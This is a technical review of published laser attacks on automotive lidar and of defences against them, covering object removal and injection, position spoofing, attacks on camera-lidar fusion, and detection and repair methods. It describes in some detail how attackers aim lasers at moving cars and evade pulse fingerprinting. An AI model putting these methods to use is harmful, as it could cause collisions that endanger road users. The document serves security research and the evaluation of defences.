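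The government's table *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* allows human drivers 1.5 seconds to react and gives a total stopping distance of 45 metres. An automated car instead needs time to complete a scan, confirm the object, plan a response and build up brake pressure. One second is an illustrative value for these steps, and a fast system may need less.

The next table gives the speed at which a car would hit an object in its path if an attack hid the object until the car was a given distance away. The wet-road column assumes 70 percent of the dry-road friction.

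| Object reappears at | Dry road, no delay | Dry road, 1 s delay | Wet road, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | 25 km/h |
| 30 m | Stops in time | 34 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 20 m | Stops in time | 55 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 10 m | 42 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |

At this speed, with a one-second delay on a dry road, the attacker can cause a collision by hiding the object only until the car is 30 metres away. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also list attacks that slow the detector down instead of deceiving it. Each extra tenth of a second of computing adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance.

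### Keeping a laser on a moving car

Earlier laser tests on moving cars had reached only about 5 kilometres an hour. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests at up to 60 kilometres an hour in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, using roadside equipment that tracked the car from about 110 metres away.

Aiming the laser is the main difficulty. At 100 metres, an error of 1 degree moves the beam 1.7 metres to the side, so it misses the lidar. Software that looked for the lidar in ordinary camera images worked at 5 metres but failed at 10, because the sensor appeared too small. The attack equipment instead used an infrared camera that admits only the lidar's wavelength. Because a lidar constantly sends out light, it appears to this camera as a bright spot, which the equipment tracked and turned the laser towards.

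A wide beam made up for small aiming errors. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from a pedestrian, the attack removed 61 percent of the pedestrian's lidar points with a single narrower beam, compared with 97 percent with the full equipment.

### An adaptive attack on pulse fingerprinting

In the group's 2023 study, pulse fingerprinting had largely defeated high-frequency removal, because few false pulses arrived with the gap that the lidar expected. Sato and colleagues reasoned that faster firing would produce more matches. If the false pulses are a time T apart and the lidar tolerates an error of τ in the gap, the chance of a match is roughly

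min(1, τ / T)

The lidar accepts about one false reading in ten when the interval between false pulses is ten times the tolerance, and nearly all of them when the interval equals the tolerance. But firing faster overheats the laser and weakens its pulses.

Adaptive high-frequency removal reduces heating because the attacker's laser fires rapidly only while the lidar scans the object to be hidden. If the object fits within 20 degrees horizontally and vertically, the laser can stay off about 97 percent of the time. The attacker needs to know roughly where the lidar is pointing, which can be detected from its light, but doesn't need to know when it will fire each pulse.

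The researchers first tested the attack on two stationary Hesai lidars with fingerprinting. In a 20-degree sector, it removed all the points from the AT128 and 96 percent from the XT32. The ordinary high-frequency attack never removed more than about 20 percent from either. A wider sector leaves the laser less time to cool, and at 60 degrees the removal rates fell to 90 percent for the AT128 and 38 percent for the XT32.

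In an outdoor test of the adaptive attack on the XT32, Apollo's PointPillars detector missed a car parked 12 metres away 98 percent of the time over 15 seconds. The XT32 had avoided a crash in all 70 runs of the 2023 collision simulation, so this result considerably weakens the case for relying on the sensor's fingerprint.

### Hiding a pedestrian at up to 60 kilometres an hour

The researchers ran the driving tests on a straight, flat private road they had rented. A person drove the car, and a lidar on the roof recorded the scene. For safety, the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The laser stood 10 metres farther down the road, so its light reached the lidar from almost the same direction as the pedestrian's echoes. The car made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour. Although the tracking started at about 110 metres, the success rates cover only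 the last 70 metres before the pedestrian, where the car had reached its test speed.

Ordinary high-frequency removal targeted a Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation, and the adaptive attack targeted the AT128. The next table gives the results at 60 kilometres an hour. An attack counts as successful in a scan if the detector misses the pedestrian. The detection rates were measured on drives without an attack.

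| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detection without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
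| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack works on a moving lidar. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian in normal driving and almost never during the attack. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective. A car that relied only on this lidar and detector, and needed one second to react, would not have detected the pedestrian before the 36.5-metre point, where it had to respond.

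Sato and colleagues emphasise that the attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance without any delay. The result is more worrying with a realistic delay, because the attack could stop earlier and still cause a collision.

The adaptive attack's 50 percent success rate at 20 to 30 metres is almost no evidence of the attack's effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian 51 percent of the time at that distance without it. The success rates of 40 to 50 percent at the other five speeds are similarly uninformative. At 0 to 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian less often during the attack (27 percent) than without it (68 percent). The paper does not explain this reversal or the poor normal detection at short range. PointPillars, which Apollo's developers had not built for the AT128, may have performed poorly on that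 sensor's point clouds.

The evidence for the adaptive attack therefore comes from greater distances. The attack raised the share of misses from 30 to 100 percent at 40 to 50 metres, and from zero to 100 percent at 50 to 70 metres. At 30 to 40 metres, the share rose from 47 to 87 percent, so the car might still detect the object in time. It crosses those 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, or about six scans, and if the scans are independent, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.87⁶ = 57 percent. The car might then brake if its tracker needs only one detection to start a track, but might not if the tracker needs more.

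Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's failures to scans in which their equipment did not receive the lidar's light and so did not fire. They propose ways to correct this but tested none of them. ATLAS used the same success rates, averaged over speeds, as the probability that its simulated laser fires. Many of the short-range misses would have happened without the attack, so those rates are a poor measure of how often the laser worked.

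The numbers also come from only four runs at 60 kilometres an hour, which together provide about 24 scans for each 10-metre stretch. Still, Sato and colleagues have shown that an attacker can keep a laser on a lidar moving at that speed on a prepared road. Their equipment aimed only from side to side, so it would have had trouble on a bumpy or hilly road.

### A false wall at 60 kilometres an hour

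Injecting false points at speed required an older lidar with predictable timing, the Velodyne VLP-32c. The researchers projected a false wall at a fixed place on the road while a person drove towards it at 60 kilometres an hour. False points on the VLP-32c appear only in pairs, but this matters little for a flat wall.

| Distance to the false wall | Average number of false points | Width of the false wall |
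|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° |

At 25 metres, 10.4 degrees spans about 4.5 metres, more than the width of a lane. Sato and colleagues conclude that hard braking would be inevitable. That is plausible, but in this test they counted points and did not report how often a detector recognised the wall, and no software controlled the brakes. ATLAS cites the work as showing that 1,000 points arranged as a wall can trigger emergency braking, which combines the point count from the fast drive with the braking from a separate, much slower test.

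### An automated vehicle under laser attack

In the slower test, the vehicle drove itself. It was a PIXKIT, a small platform for developing automated vehicles, with one VLP-32c lidar and an older version of the Autoware driving software. The test was closed-loop, meaning the software's decisions moved the vehicle and so changed what the lidar measured next.

The researchers placed an inflatable model the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of it. During high-frequency removal, the software's driving mode stayed on "forward" and the vehicle hit the inflatable at up to 5 kilometres an hour. In the injection test, the vehicle accelerated to 15 kilometres an hour, the most that the test road allowed. It stopped before the false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

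The low speeds in these tests made the vehicles easier to aim at but a crash harder to cause. At 5 kilometres an hour, a vehicle braking firmly stops in about 14 centimetres, or 1.5 metres with a one-second delay, so the attack had to hide the model almost until contact. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could have failed 30 metres away and still caused a crash. The stop for the false wall shows that the attack can block a vehicle, but stopping from 15 kilometres an hour is not dangerous in itself.

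Autoware found obstacles in this test using Euclidean clustering, not a neural network. Euclidean clustering groups points that lie close together and treats a large enough group as an object, so it reports a wall without having learned what walls look like. When high-frequency removal scatters an object's points, the groups break up, but a neural network might still recognise a car from the few points that remain. A neural network might also reject a wall that resembles nothing in its training data. The outcome for a modern detector could therefore differ in either direction.

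The paper does not report how many times the researchers repeated each closed-loop test, but these tests were the first published demonstration of a laser attack on a vehicle controlled by driving software. The mirror tests in *Seeing is Deceiving* also used a car driven by Autoware.

### What closed-loop simulation adds

In a recorded drive, the next scan is the same whatever the software decides. If an attack fails for a moment and the car slows down, the car gains time and more scans in which to detect a pedestrian. Unlike a recording, a closed-loop simulation can reproduce this benefit. Researchers can also use simulation to study collisions at speeds too dangerous for a test road, and to repeat the same encounter with another tracker or a longer braking delay.

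Simulation can also reveal failures that random tests miss. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, researchers tuned a driving system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. A search algorithm then found harmful errors in a variety of city and motorway scenarios, for two different planners. A low collision rate under ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand errors chosen by an attacker, although the study does not show that a laser could produce such errors.

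The conclusions depend on the simulation's assumptions. In that study, other road users followed movements calculated in advance, so nobody behind the car could brake or swerve in response to it. The 2023 collision simulations assumed that the laser stays on target. The 2025 driving tests support this assumption only for one lidar on a straight road, not for a bend or a car with several lidars. The braking delay can also determine whether the simulated car crashes. When an object reappears 30 metres away on a dry road, the car stops safely if there is no delay, but crashes at 34 kilometres an hour if the delay is one second.

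### Misleading a vehicle about its position

On a local road, a position error of about 0.3 metres is enough to put a car onto the lane line. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked the scan matching that many vehicles use to estimate their position. In a street with buildings on all sides, a laser that disturbs one sector of the scan has little effect, because the walls in other directions still fix the position. In an open area, the estimate may depend mostly on a few objects in one direction. The researchers scored places along a route by how much the matching depended on points within reach of a single laser, and attacked where the score was high.

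Researchers tested the attack outdoors on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar. High-frequency removal caused average position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in three localisation programs, and injection caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. All three programs used lidar alone, without satellite positioning or motion sensors. The researchers also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which left fewer features in the scans.

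Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving*, examined the normal distributions transform (NDT), a matching method used by both Autoware and Apollo. NDT divides the map into cells, describes the points in each cell by their average position and spread, and searches for the vehicle position that best fits the new scan to the cells. It ignores points that have no map cell nearby, so false points in the middle of the road have no effect. But false points that start on a real wall and slide slowly along it can drag the position estimate with them. NDT starts each search from the previous estimate, so a large error can remain after the attack ends.

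In simulation, this caused errors of up to 24 metres. When the software also used speed and motion sensors, the largest errors in the four test scenes averaged between 7 and 12 metres. The researchers then let Autoware drive. An error of 4.9 metres made the vehicle turn right into the opposing lane, and an error of 6.4 metres made it turn left onto the pavement, where it stopped because its lidar detected guardrails and plants. In both cases, the vehicle failed to stop at a traffic light because its estimated position was already past the line.

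The simulation used no laser, and its walls moved exactly as intended. In the tests with a stationary vehicle, the walls moved at only 0.1 metres a second, so a shift of 5 metres would take 50 seconds. That might be possible while a car waits at a red light, but a moving car would usually have left the attacker's range by then.

Motion sensors alone do not prevent these attacks. The 2026 attack D-SLAMSpoof, by Nagata and colleagues, moves a false wall towards and away from the lidar at the speed that disrupts the matching most. In simulated drives, it produced an error of at least 3 metres in 87 percent of trials, compared with 23 percent for a wall at a fixed distance. In a real indoor test using a small sensor platform with a VLP-16 lidar, it succeeded nearly every time, including against two programs that combine lidar with motion sensors. However, the 100 trials for each program were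 repeated calculations with different random values, not separate drives. The attack needs a predictable scan, so the researchers expect it to be less effective against lidars with timing randomisation or fingerprinting.

### Vehicles without a public test

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a lidar attack on a robotaxi in service or on a lidar-equipped car from a dealer. The AT128 is a mass-produced automotive lidar, but the researchers mounted it on their own test car and used separate detection software. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that fleets such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. According to their conference slides, they informed five lidar suppliers and eight driving companies before publication, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate, though it is not clear from this whether its cars were vulnerable.

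Public tests also seem to be missing for:

- a vehicle that drives itself at more than 15 kilometres an hour during a laser attack;
- a self-driving vehicle whose lidar has pulse fingerprinting, under the adaptive attack;
- a self-driving vehicle that combines several lidars with cameras and radar, under a laser attack;
- a vehicle with end-to-end driving software, under a laser attack;
- a road vehicle that steers by a position that a laser has falsified.

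Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* reports that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is examining or has recently examined commercial Chinese-made lidars for security risks, with money from one or more vehicle companies. The laboratory has not commented. The review concentrates on cyber risks, such as someone disabling many sensors at once, so its results, even if published, might not show how a complete car responds to a roadside laser.

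## Tests of defences, including the use of several sensors

Pulse fingerprinting largely stopped high-frequency removal attacks until researchers designed an attack to evade it. A defence should therefore be tested against attackers who know how it works, as well as against older attacks. It should also be tested on ordinary driving data, because a check that mistakes real objects for attacks can cause accidents. Researchers nearly always report how many attacks a defence catches, but many give no false-alarm rate or assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

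### How false alarms add up

Suppose that a defence wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1 percent of ordinary scans. If p is the false-alarm rate per scan, the expected number of false alarms in n scans is n × p. If the scans are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At ten scans a second, the lidar makes 36,000 scans an hour. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 scans therefore produces 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. The chance of at least one within ten minutes is 99.8 percent. To get down to one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the developer needs a rate of about one in 36 million scans.

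The developer could require three alarms in a row before the vehicle responds. If errors were independent from scan to scan, that would leave one false alarm in about 28,000 hours. But errors tend to persist, because a glass front that causes a false alarm in one scan is still there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for two more scans also delays the response to a real attack.

A false alarm endangers the traffic behind if the software responds by braking, and hides a real car if it responds by deleting the suspicious object.

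### Beams that pass through a solid car

A real car 6 metres ahead stops about 2,000 beams. If an attacker creates a false car there from 60 points, most of the other beams continue and hit whatever lies behind it. Sun and colleagues based a defence called CARLO on this difference. For each box that the detector reports, CARLO first calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the cone of beams that covers the box

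In this example, g would be 0.97 if all the other beams ended behind the box. For a real car it is much lower. The calculation takes about 5 milliseconds, but points from the road can make the result unclear. In doubtful cases, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that the beams passed through unobstructed. This second step takes about 100 milliseconds, but it completely separated real cars from false ones in the researchers' data. Because it is used only in doubtful cases, the average time for each vehicle is 8.5 milliseconds.

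The tests added false cars of up to 200 points to KITTI scans, 5 to 8 metres ahead. CARLO cut the success rate of the strongest attack from more than 95 percent to less than 9.5 percent on three detectors. Adding CARLO to the original PointPillars also raised its average precision for moderately difficult cars from 76.9 to 78.6, because CARLO rejected some of the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

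At least 99.5 percent of the boxes that CARLO rejected were false cars, but this figure depends on how many false cars the test contained. If each scan contained one and CARLO rejected 95 percent of them, the other 0.5 percent of rejections could amount to about 5 real cars in every 1,000 scans. At ten scans a second, CARLO would then reject a real car about every 20 seconds. Sun and colleagues found that the real cars rejected in the test were all at least 40 metres away, which they considered too far to affect immediate driving. However, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour on a wet road needs 45 metres to stop if there is a one-second delay before it brakes.

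The same researchers tried to defeat CARLO with an optimised attack that made the detected box smaller. The attack failed, but it could only rotate or shift the false points as a group. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found simpler ways around the defence. At 30 metres, false cars fooled the protected detectors almost as often as the unprotected ones, because fewer beams cover a distant car and the missing points stand out less. The researchers also placed up to 200 random false points behind real cars, so that beams seemed to pass through them. In the worst cases, CARLO then rejected 40 percent or more of the real cars at 50 metres. Installing CARLO would therefore let an attacker who can only add points hide a real car.

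CARLO checks for beams that pass through a detected car, so it also relies on the attacker having too few points to replace every echo in a false car's outline. Since 2023, researchers have injected more than 6,000 points into an older lidar. If a false car does replace every echo in its outline, the lidar records no beams passing through it.

*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) examines the region behind a detected object, where a solid object should leave a shadow without lidar points. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt this defence, they got much worse results than its developers: it rejected 43 to 97 percent of real objects, depending on the detector. They explain that the developers had tuned the defence on the test data and given it the correct bounding boxes, which a car on the road does not have. A slightly misplaced box puts the expected shadow in the wrong place.

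Shadows can also reveal hidden objects, but Kim and Kaur point out that this fails if the attacker hides the object without leaving a shadow. The Shadow Hack sheet instead creates a shadow where there is no object.

Sun and colleagues' second defence, sequential view fusion, builds the physics into the detector. It arranges the points as they appear from the lidar, where sparse false points are scattered among background points. A network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and the detector uses these estimates together with the points. With this defence, the strongest attack succeeded less than 4.5 percent of the time. The defence requires retraining the detector, and average precision for cars that were moderately difficult to detect fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

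### Objects that move implausibly

Other defences compare successive scans. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects will move and compares the prediction with the detected boxes. The prototype detected more than 98 percent of attacks, with a recall of 91 percent for false cars, and could process 41 scans a second. Neither percentage measures how often it rejects a real car. *ADoPT* (2023) checks consistency between individual points instead of whole boxes, which could reveal smaller irregularities. For example, the false shapes that Sato's group injected into a VLP-16 moved back and forth by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan, which a parked car would not do.

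A false car that imitates a parked one is hard for motion checks to detect. Kim and Kaur note that these checks may have difficulty with objects that move little or not at all.

Tracking software already contains a simple check over time. It predicts an object's next position and accepts a new detection only if

z² / σ² < limit

where z is the distance between the prediction and the detection and σ is the error the software expects. In one dimension, a limit of 6.6 accepts 99 percent of genuine measurements. If σ is 1 metre, the software accepts any jump of up to 2.6 metres. At five updates a second, an attacker could shift a car by 2.6 metres in each update, and the tracker would interpret the shift as a speed of 13 metres a second. The check limits how fast a false position can change, but over several seconds the total error can still become large.

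The memory module tested in ATLAS made removal attacks slightly less successful but injection attacks slightly more successful, so giving the detector a memory is not a general solution either.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer adds attacks to the training data. Ideally, the developer searches for the most harmful change to each scan and then adjusts the detector to it:

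minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(P′), G)

Here θ is the detector's parameters, L is the loss, G is the set of correct boxes, and the maximum is over every altered scan P′ that the attacker could produce. Finding this maximum is feasible if each point can move only a little. Sun and colleagues argue that laser injection doesn't meet this condition, because false points can appear far from any real ones.

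In one test of a defence, researchers generated 100 false cars of 60 points each, put two into every KITTI training scan, and retrained two detectors. The attack success rate fell from 83.6 to 70.1 percent for PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 percent for PointRCNN. But average precision for the most difficult real cars, many of them partly hidden, dropped by more than 10 percent. The detectors had apparently become less likely to classify any sparse pattern as a car, without learning when such patterns are plausible.

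Retraining worked much better against rooftop objects, and it did not reduce accuracy. An object on a car's roof leaves most of the car's own points in place, so the detector can learn to rely on them. A sparse false car in front of the lidar looks the same as a real car behind an obstruction, unless the detector takes the obstruction into account.

If the developers had also used ground-truth sampling, which is common, the training would have rewarded the detectors for reporting some pasted cars and penalised them for reporting others.

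### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A certificate replaces the test with a mathematical proof that no attack of a certain size can change the result. One method takes many random samples of k points from an object with n points, has a classifier label each sample, and adopts the label with the most votes. If an attacker moves r of the n points, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

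P = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The votes of those samples cannot change, so the attacker can influence at most a share 1 − P of all votes, wherever the moved points end up.

The parked car at 40 metres has 170 points, and in this example 90 percent of 10-point samples are labelled "car" and the rest "not a car". If an attacker moves 8 points, the probability P that a sample contains none of them is 0.61, so at least 51 percent of the votes still go to "car" and the label does not change. With 9 moved points, the share could fall to 47 percent. The certificate therefore covers any change to up to 8 points, about 5 percent of the car's total. The developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

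The defence loses accuracy because each sample contains only 10 of the car's 170 points. Samples of 30 points would be easier to classify correctly, but the guarantee would then cover only 3 moved points, even if 99 percent of the samples were classified as "car".

Such a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. It also assumes that other software has already separated the object's points from the rest of the scene, which is much of a detector's task. Above all, it covers far smaller changes than lasers can cause. High-frequency removal eliminated 78 percent of the points in the attacked part of a VLP-16 scan, which would be about 133 of the 170.

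### Detecting a jammed lidar

High-frequency removal leaves conspicuous noise, so it should be easier to recognise than a well-made false car. Sato and colleagues expect that software can detect the random pattern of points, for example by measuring its disorder.

Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, studied attacks on moving vehicles and ways to detect them. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, they detected at least 90 percent of jamming attacks at cruising speed. This detection rate can't be judged without a false-alarm rate, since software that raised the alarm in every scan would detect 100 percent of attacks.

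Yoshioka Lab's *LiDARセキュリティ最前線(2025年)* (2025), a set of slides from the Keio University group that took part in that work, describes a method that detects attacks from the lidar's raw signal. An attack laser that fires at regular intervals produces a strong peak at one frequency, which a Fourier transform reveals by splitting the signal into its frequencies. The software joins the signals from several measurements, subtracts the average and raises an alarm if any frequency exceeds a threshold. As the researchers raised the threshold, false alarms fell faster than detections, so a suitable threshold could keep most of the detections. Using at least two measurements raised the detection rate by 5 percent. The method needs little computing power and does not depend on the lidar model, but an attacker who knew about it could weaken the peak by firing irregularly.

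### Repairing the data before detection

Detecting an attack does not recover the real lidar points it removed, such as those from a pedestrian. PULSAR-Net, the system presented in *Neural Reconstruction*, tries to recover them. A lidar normally keeps only the strongest peak in the light it receives. During an attack, the discarded signal usually still contains the real echo, which is weaker than the attacker's pulses.

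Many newer lidars measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses reach all the active receivers, while the real echoes differ with the distance to each object. A neural network uses this difference to mark the false pulses. The software then removes them and takes the strongest remaining peak as the echo. Subtracting the average signal across the receivers worked much worse, because it left some false pulses behind and weakened the real echoes.

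The researchers trained the network only on simulated attacks and then tested it on a real lidar that they had developed with a large manufacturer. The test covered 700 scans from four stationary and three driving scenes, with vehicles moving at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Stationary, no attack | Stationary, attack | Stationary, repaired | Driving, attack | Driving, repaired |
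|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 53.8 |

With CenterPoint, the best of the three detectors, the repair recovered 92 percent of the hidden vehicles in the stationary scenes and 73 percent in the driving scenes. These are the strongest results described here for any defence against jamming, and they come from tests with a physical attack. The driving scenes have no attack-free baseline, because the researchers couldn't repeat the drives exactly. Seven scenes is also a small sample.

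The method depends on taking several measurements at once. In simulations with one measurement at a time, it still put 68 percent of the points in nuScenes scans within half a metre of their true distance, but the other 32 percent were enough to reduce CenterPoint's score to 0.2, compared with 72.7 without an attack. An attacker could in theory send different pulses to different receivers, but the researchers consider this impractical because it would require aiming several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, at a moving sensor. They also describe their simulated attack as stronger than any known one, but the adaptive attack on fingerprinted lidars fires faster, and they did not test PULSAR-Net against that attack on the real sensor.

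The researchers acknowledge that the repair may create objects that do not exist, and that they did not analyse this for driving. They recommend switching the repair on only after another program detects an attack. A false alarm would then only start an unnecessary repair, which is much safer than braking or deleting an object. The repair runs at about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, faster than the 10 to 20 that driving software typically needs.

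A different kind of defence counters physical objects placed around a car to hide it. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented as a poster at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes software that uses a generative network to predict where the hidden car's surface should be. The software removes suspicious points near that surface and passes the rest to the detector. It needs no advance knowledge of the objects' number, shape or position, and works with any detector. The researchers tested it on public data and in three physical scenarios, and report high detection rates with little delay.

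The detection rate here is the share of attacked scans in which the defence finds the hidden car, so it does not measure how the defence performs in ordinary scenes. Someone loading luggage into a car also produces points near its surface, and a defence that removed those points would hide the person. A test on scans of people close to parked cars would show whether this happens.

### Whether cameras catch a lidar attack

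A common reply to all these attacks is that the car also has cameras and radar. Cao and colleagues suggested sensor fusion as a defence in 2019, and Hallyburton and colleagues were the first to test it systematically against laser injection. They put false cars into KITTI lidar scans, left the camera images unchanged, and ran four detectors that combine both. Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD reported the false car in less than 5 percent of cases. EPNet remained vulnerable, probably because it generally reports objects on weak evidence. Even without an attack, nearly 40 percent of the objects it reported were false.

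This is good evidence that some kinds of fusion filter out simple injections, but the result does not hold for every kind. In ATLAS, LoGoNet also received unaltered camera images, yet it reported a false parked car in 37 percent of attempts, about as often as the detectors that used a single lidar scan. A detector that searches for cars only where the camera has found one will ignore false points on an empty road, but one that merges the data in a neural network may learn to rely on lidar when the two sensors conflict.

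Fusion has done worse against attacks that hide real objects from the lidar. In the 2023 experiments with attacks that exploited the lidar's minimum range, two fusion systems went from detecting most cars to detecting fewer than one in ten, although the cars were still visible in the camera images.

### False points behind a real car

An attacker can also avoid the conflict with the camera. An object that is x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears in the image at a distance from the centre of

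u = F × x / z

where F is the camera's focal length. Every point with the same ratio of x to z falls on the same spot, so a single image does not fix the distance. A real car in the image therefore defines a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that extends away from the camera. In the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, the laser places false points inside this region, in front of or behind the real car. The camera confirms that there is a car in that direction, and the false points supply the wrong distance.

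In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it. Frustum-PointNet, which detects only one object per box in the camera image, reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. A driving system using this result would overestimate the distance to the car by about 7 metres.

They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, using up to 200 false points. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one attack created a false car. For every detector except EPNet, half of the real cars at 35 metres disappeared under at least one attack. These figures are the shares of cars that were open to attack. An attacker on the road would succeed less often, because they would not know how many points to use or where to place them.

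The defences that rely on the physics of lidar failed to stop most of the successful attacks. CARLO missed 92 to 100 percent of them, depending on the detector, because the real car blocks most of the beams that would have passed through the false car. Sequential view fusion missed 90 percent, and Shadow-Catcher missed 58 to 91 percent.

Tracking did not stop the attack either. In one case, false detections over two seconds made a stationary car at a junction seem to accelerate towards the automated car. The tracker accepted eight out of ten and predicted a collision about a second later. In another, five false detections within one second made a car ahead on a motorway seem to pull away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up. In a simulator, Apollo made an emergency stop, but the researchers had calculated its commands from edited recordings and then replayed them.

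The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers used a VLP-16 and a laser aimed over the roof of a target car to move a group of false points to different distances behind it, with both the lidar and the laser stationary. They also report that a random cluster of points works about as well as the outline of a car, so the attack would work even with an imprecise laser. But the simulated clusters had a standard deviation of only 10 centimetres along the beam, the direction in which timing errors move a point. Timing randomisation spreads points over metres, so the result does not apply to lidars that use it.

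Two cameras side by side would make the attack much harder, because they can measure distance:

z = F × B / d

where B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift of the object between the two images. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car at 25 metres shifts by 40 pixels and a car at 32 metres by 31, a difference that software can measure easily. Radar measures distance too, so it would also contradict the false points. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* quotes Hallyburton as calling stereo cameras a more reliable check. He adds that nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two sensors agree or what to do if they don't.

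### Attacks on both sensors

An attacker can also target the camera. A physical object's shape affects both the lidar points and the image, and its colour affects the image. Someone who knows both neural networks can adjust the object's shape and surface until the sum of the lidar and camera detectors' confidence scores is small. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), by Cao, Wang and others, uses this approach to defeat sensor fusion, with consequences for a complete driving system.

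With such objects, an attacker does not have to defeat each sensor separately, but optimising them requires access to the detectors or close copies of them. Hallyburton and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had studied whether the objects also work on other detectors. The rooftop objects transferred poorly between some lidar detectors, so success against an unknown fusion system is far from certain.

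Lasers can also disturb cameras. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, found that a laser pattern that needs no adjustment during the attack made object recognition less accurate and interfered with the combination of camera and lidar data. Their software for detecting such attacks was more than 90 percent accurate on a small onboard computer. If it raised a false alarm on even 1 percent of ordinary images, a car processing ten images a second would have one every ten seconds on average.

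Sato and colleagues consider fusion "far from being sufficient" as a defence. They argue that several attack devices could target several lidars, and that overlapping lidars interfere with each other, so a single lidar probably covers each area. They also cite their own collision test as evidence that automated cars rely heavily on lidar. But the test vehicle used only its one lidar to detect obstacles, so the test cannot show how a system with fusion would have responded.

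### When the sensors disagree

In an injection attack, the lidar detects an obstacle that is absent from the camera image. If the software relies on the lidar, the car brakes unnecessarily, but software that relies on the camera in such conflicts will eventually ignore a pedestrian in dark clothes whom only the lidar has detected. In a removal attack, the camera detects a pedestrian but the lidar data show an empty road. Braking is then correct, but a car that always brakes when the camera alone detects a person will also brake for a picture of a person on the back of a van.

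A calculation shows why no fixed rule for combining two sensors handles both attacks. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1 percent of empty places, independently of the others. Assume also that the lidar is always wrong during an attack.

| The car brakes if | Missed, no attack | False, no attack | Missed, lidar removal | False, lidar injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
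| Lidar or camera reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Lidar and camera both report it | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of lidar, camera and radar report it | 0.7% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 2% |

A third sensor helps considerably, but the car still misses nearly 10 percent of obstacles during a removal attack. The calculation also overstates the benefit of the three-sensor rule, because sensors do not fail independently in heavy rain and differ in how well they detect a pedestrian at night. A vote between camera and lidar on whether there is a car in a certain direction would not catch the frustum attack, so the sensors would also have to compare distances.

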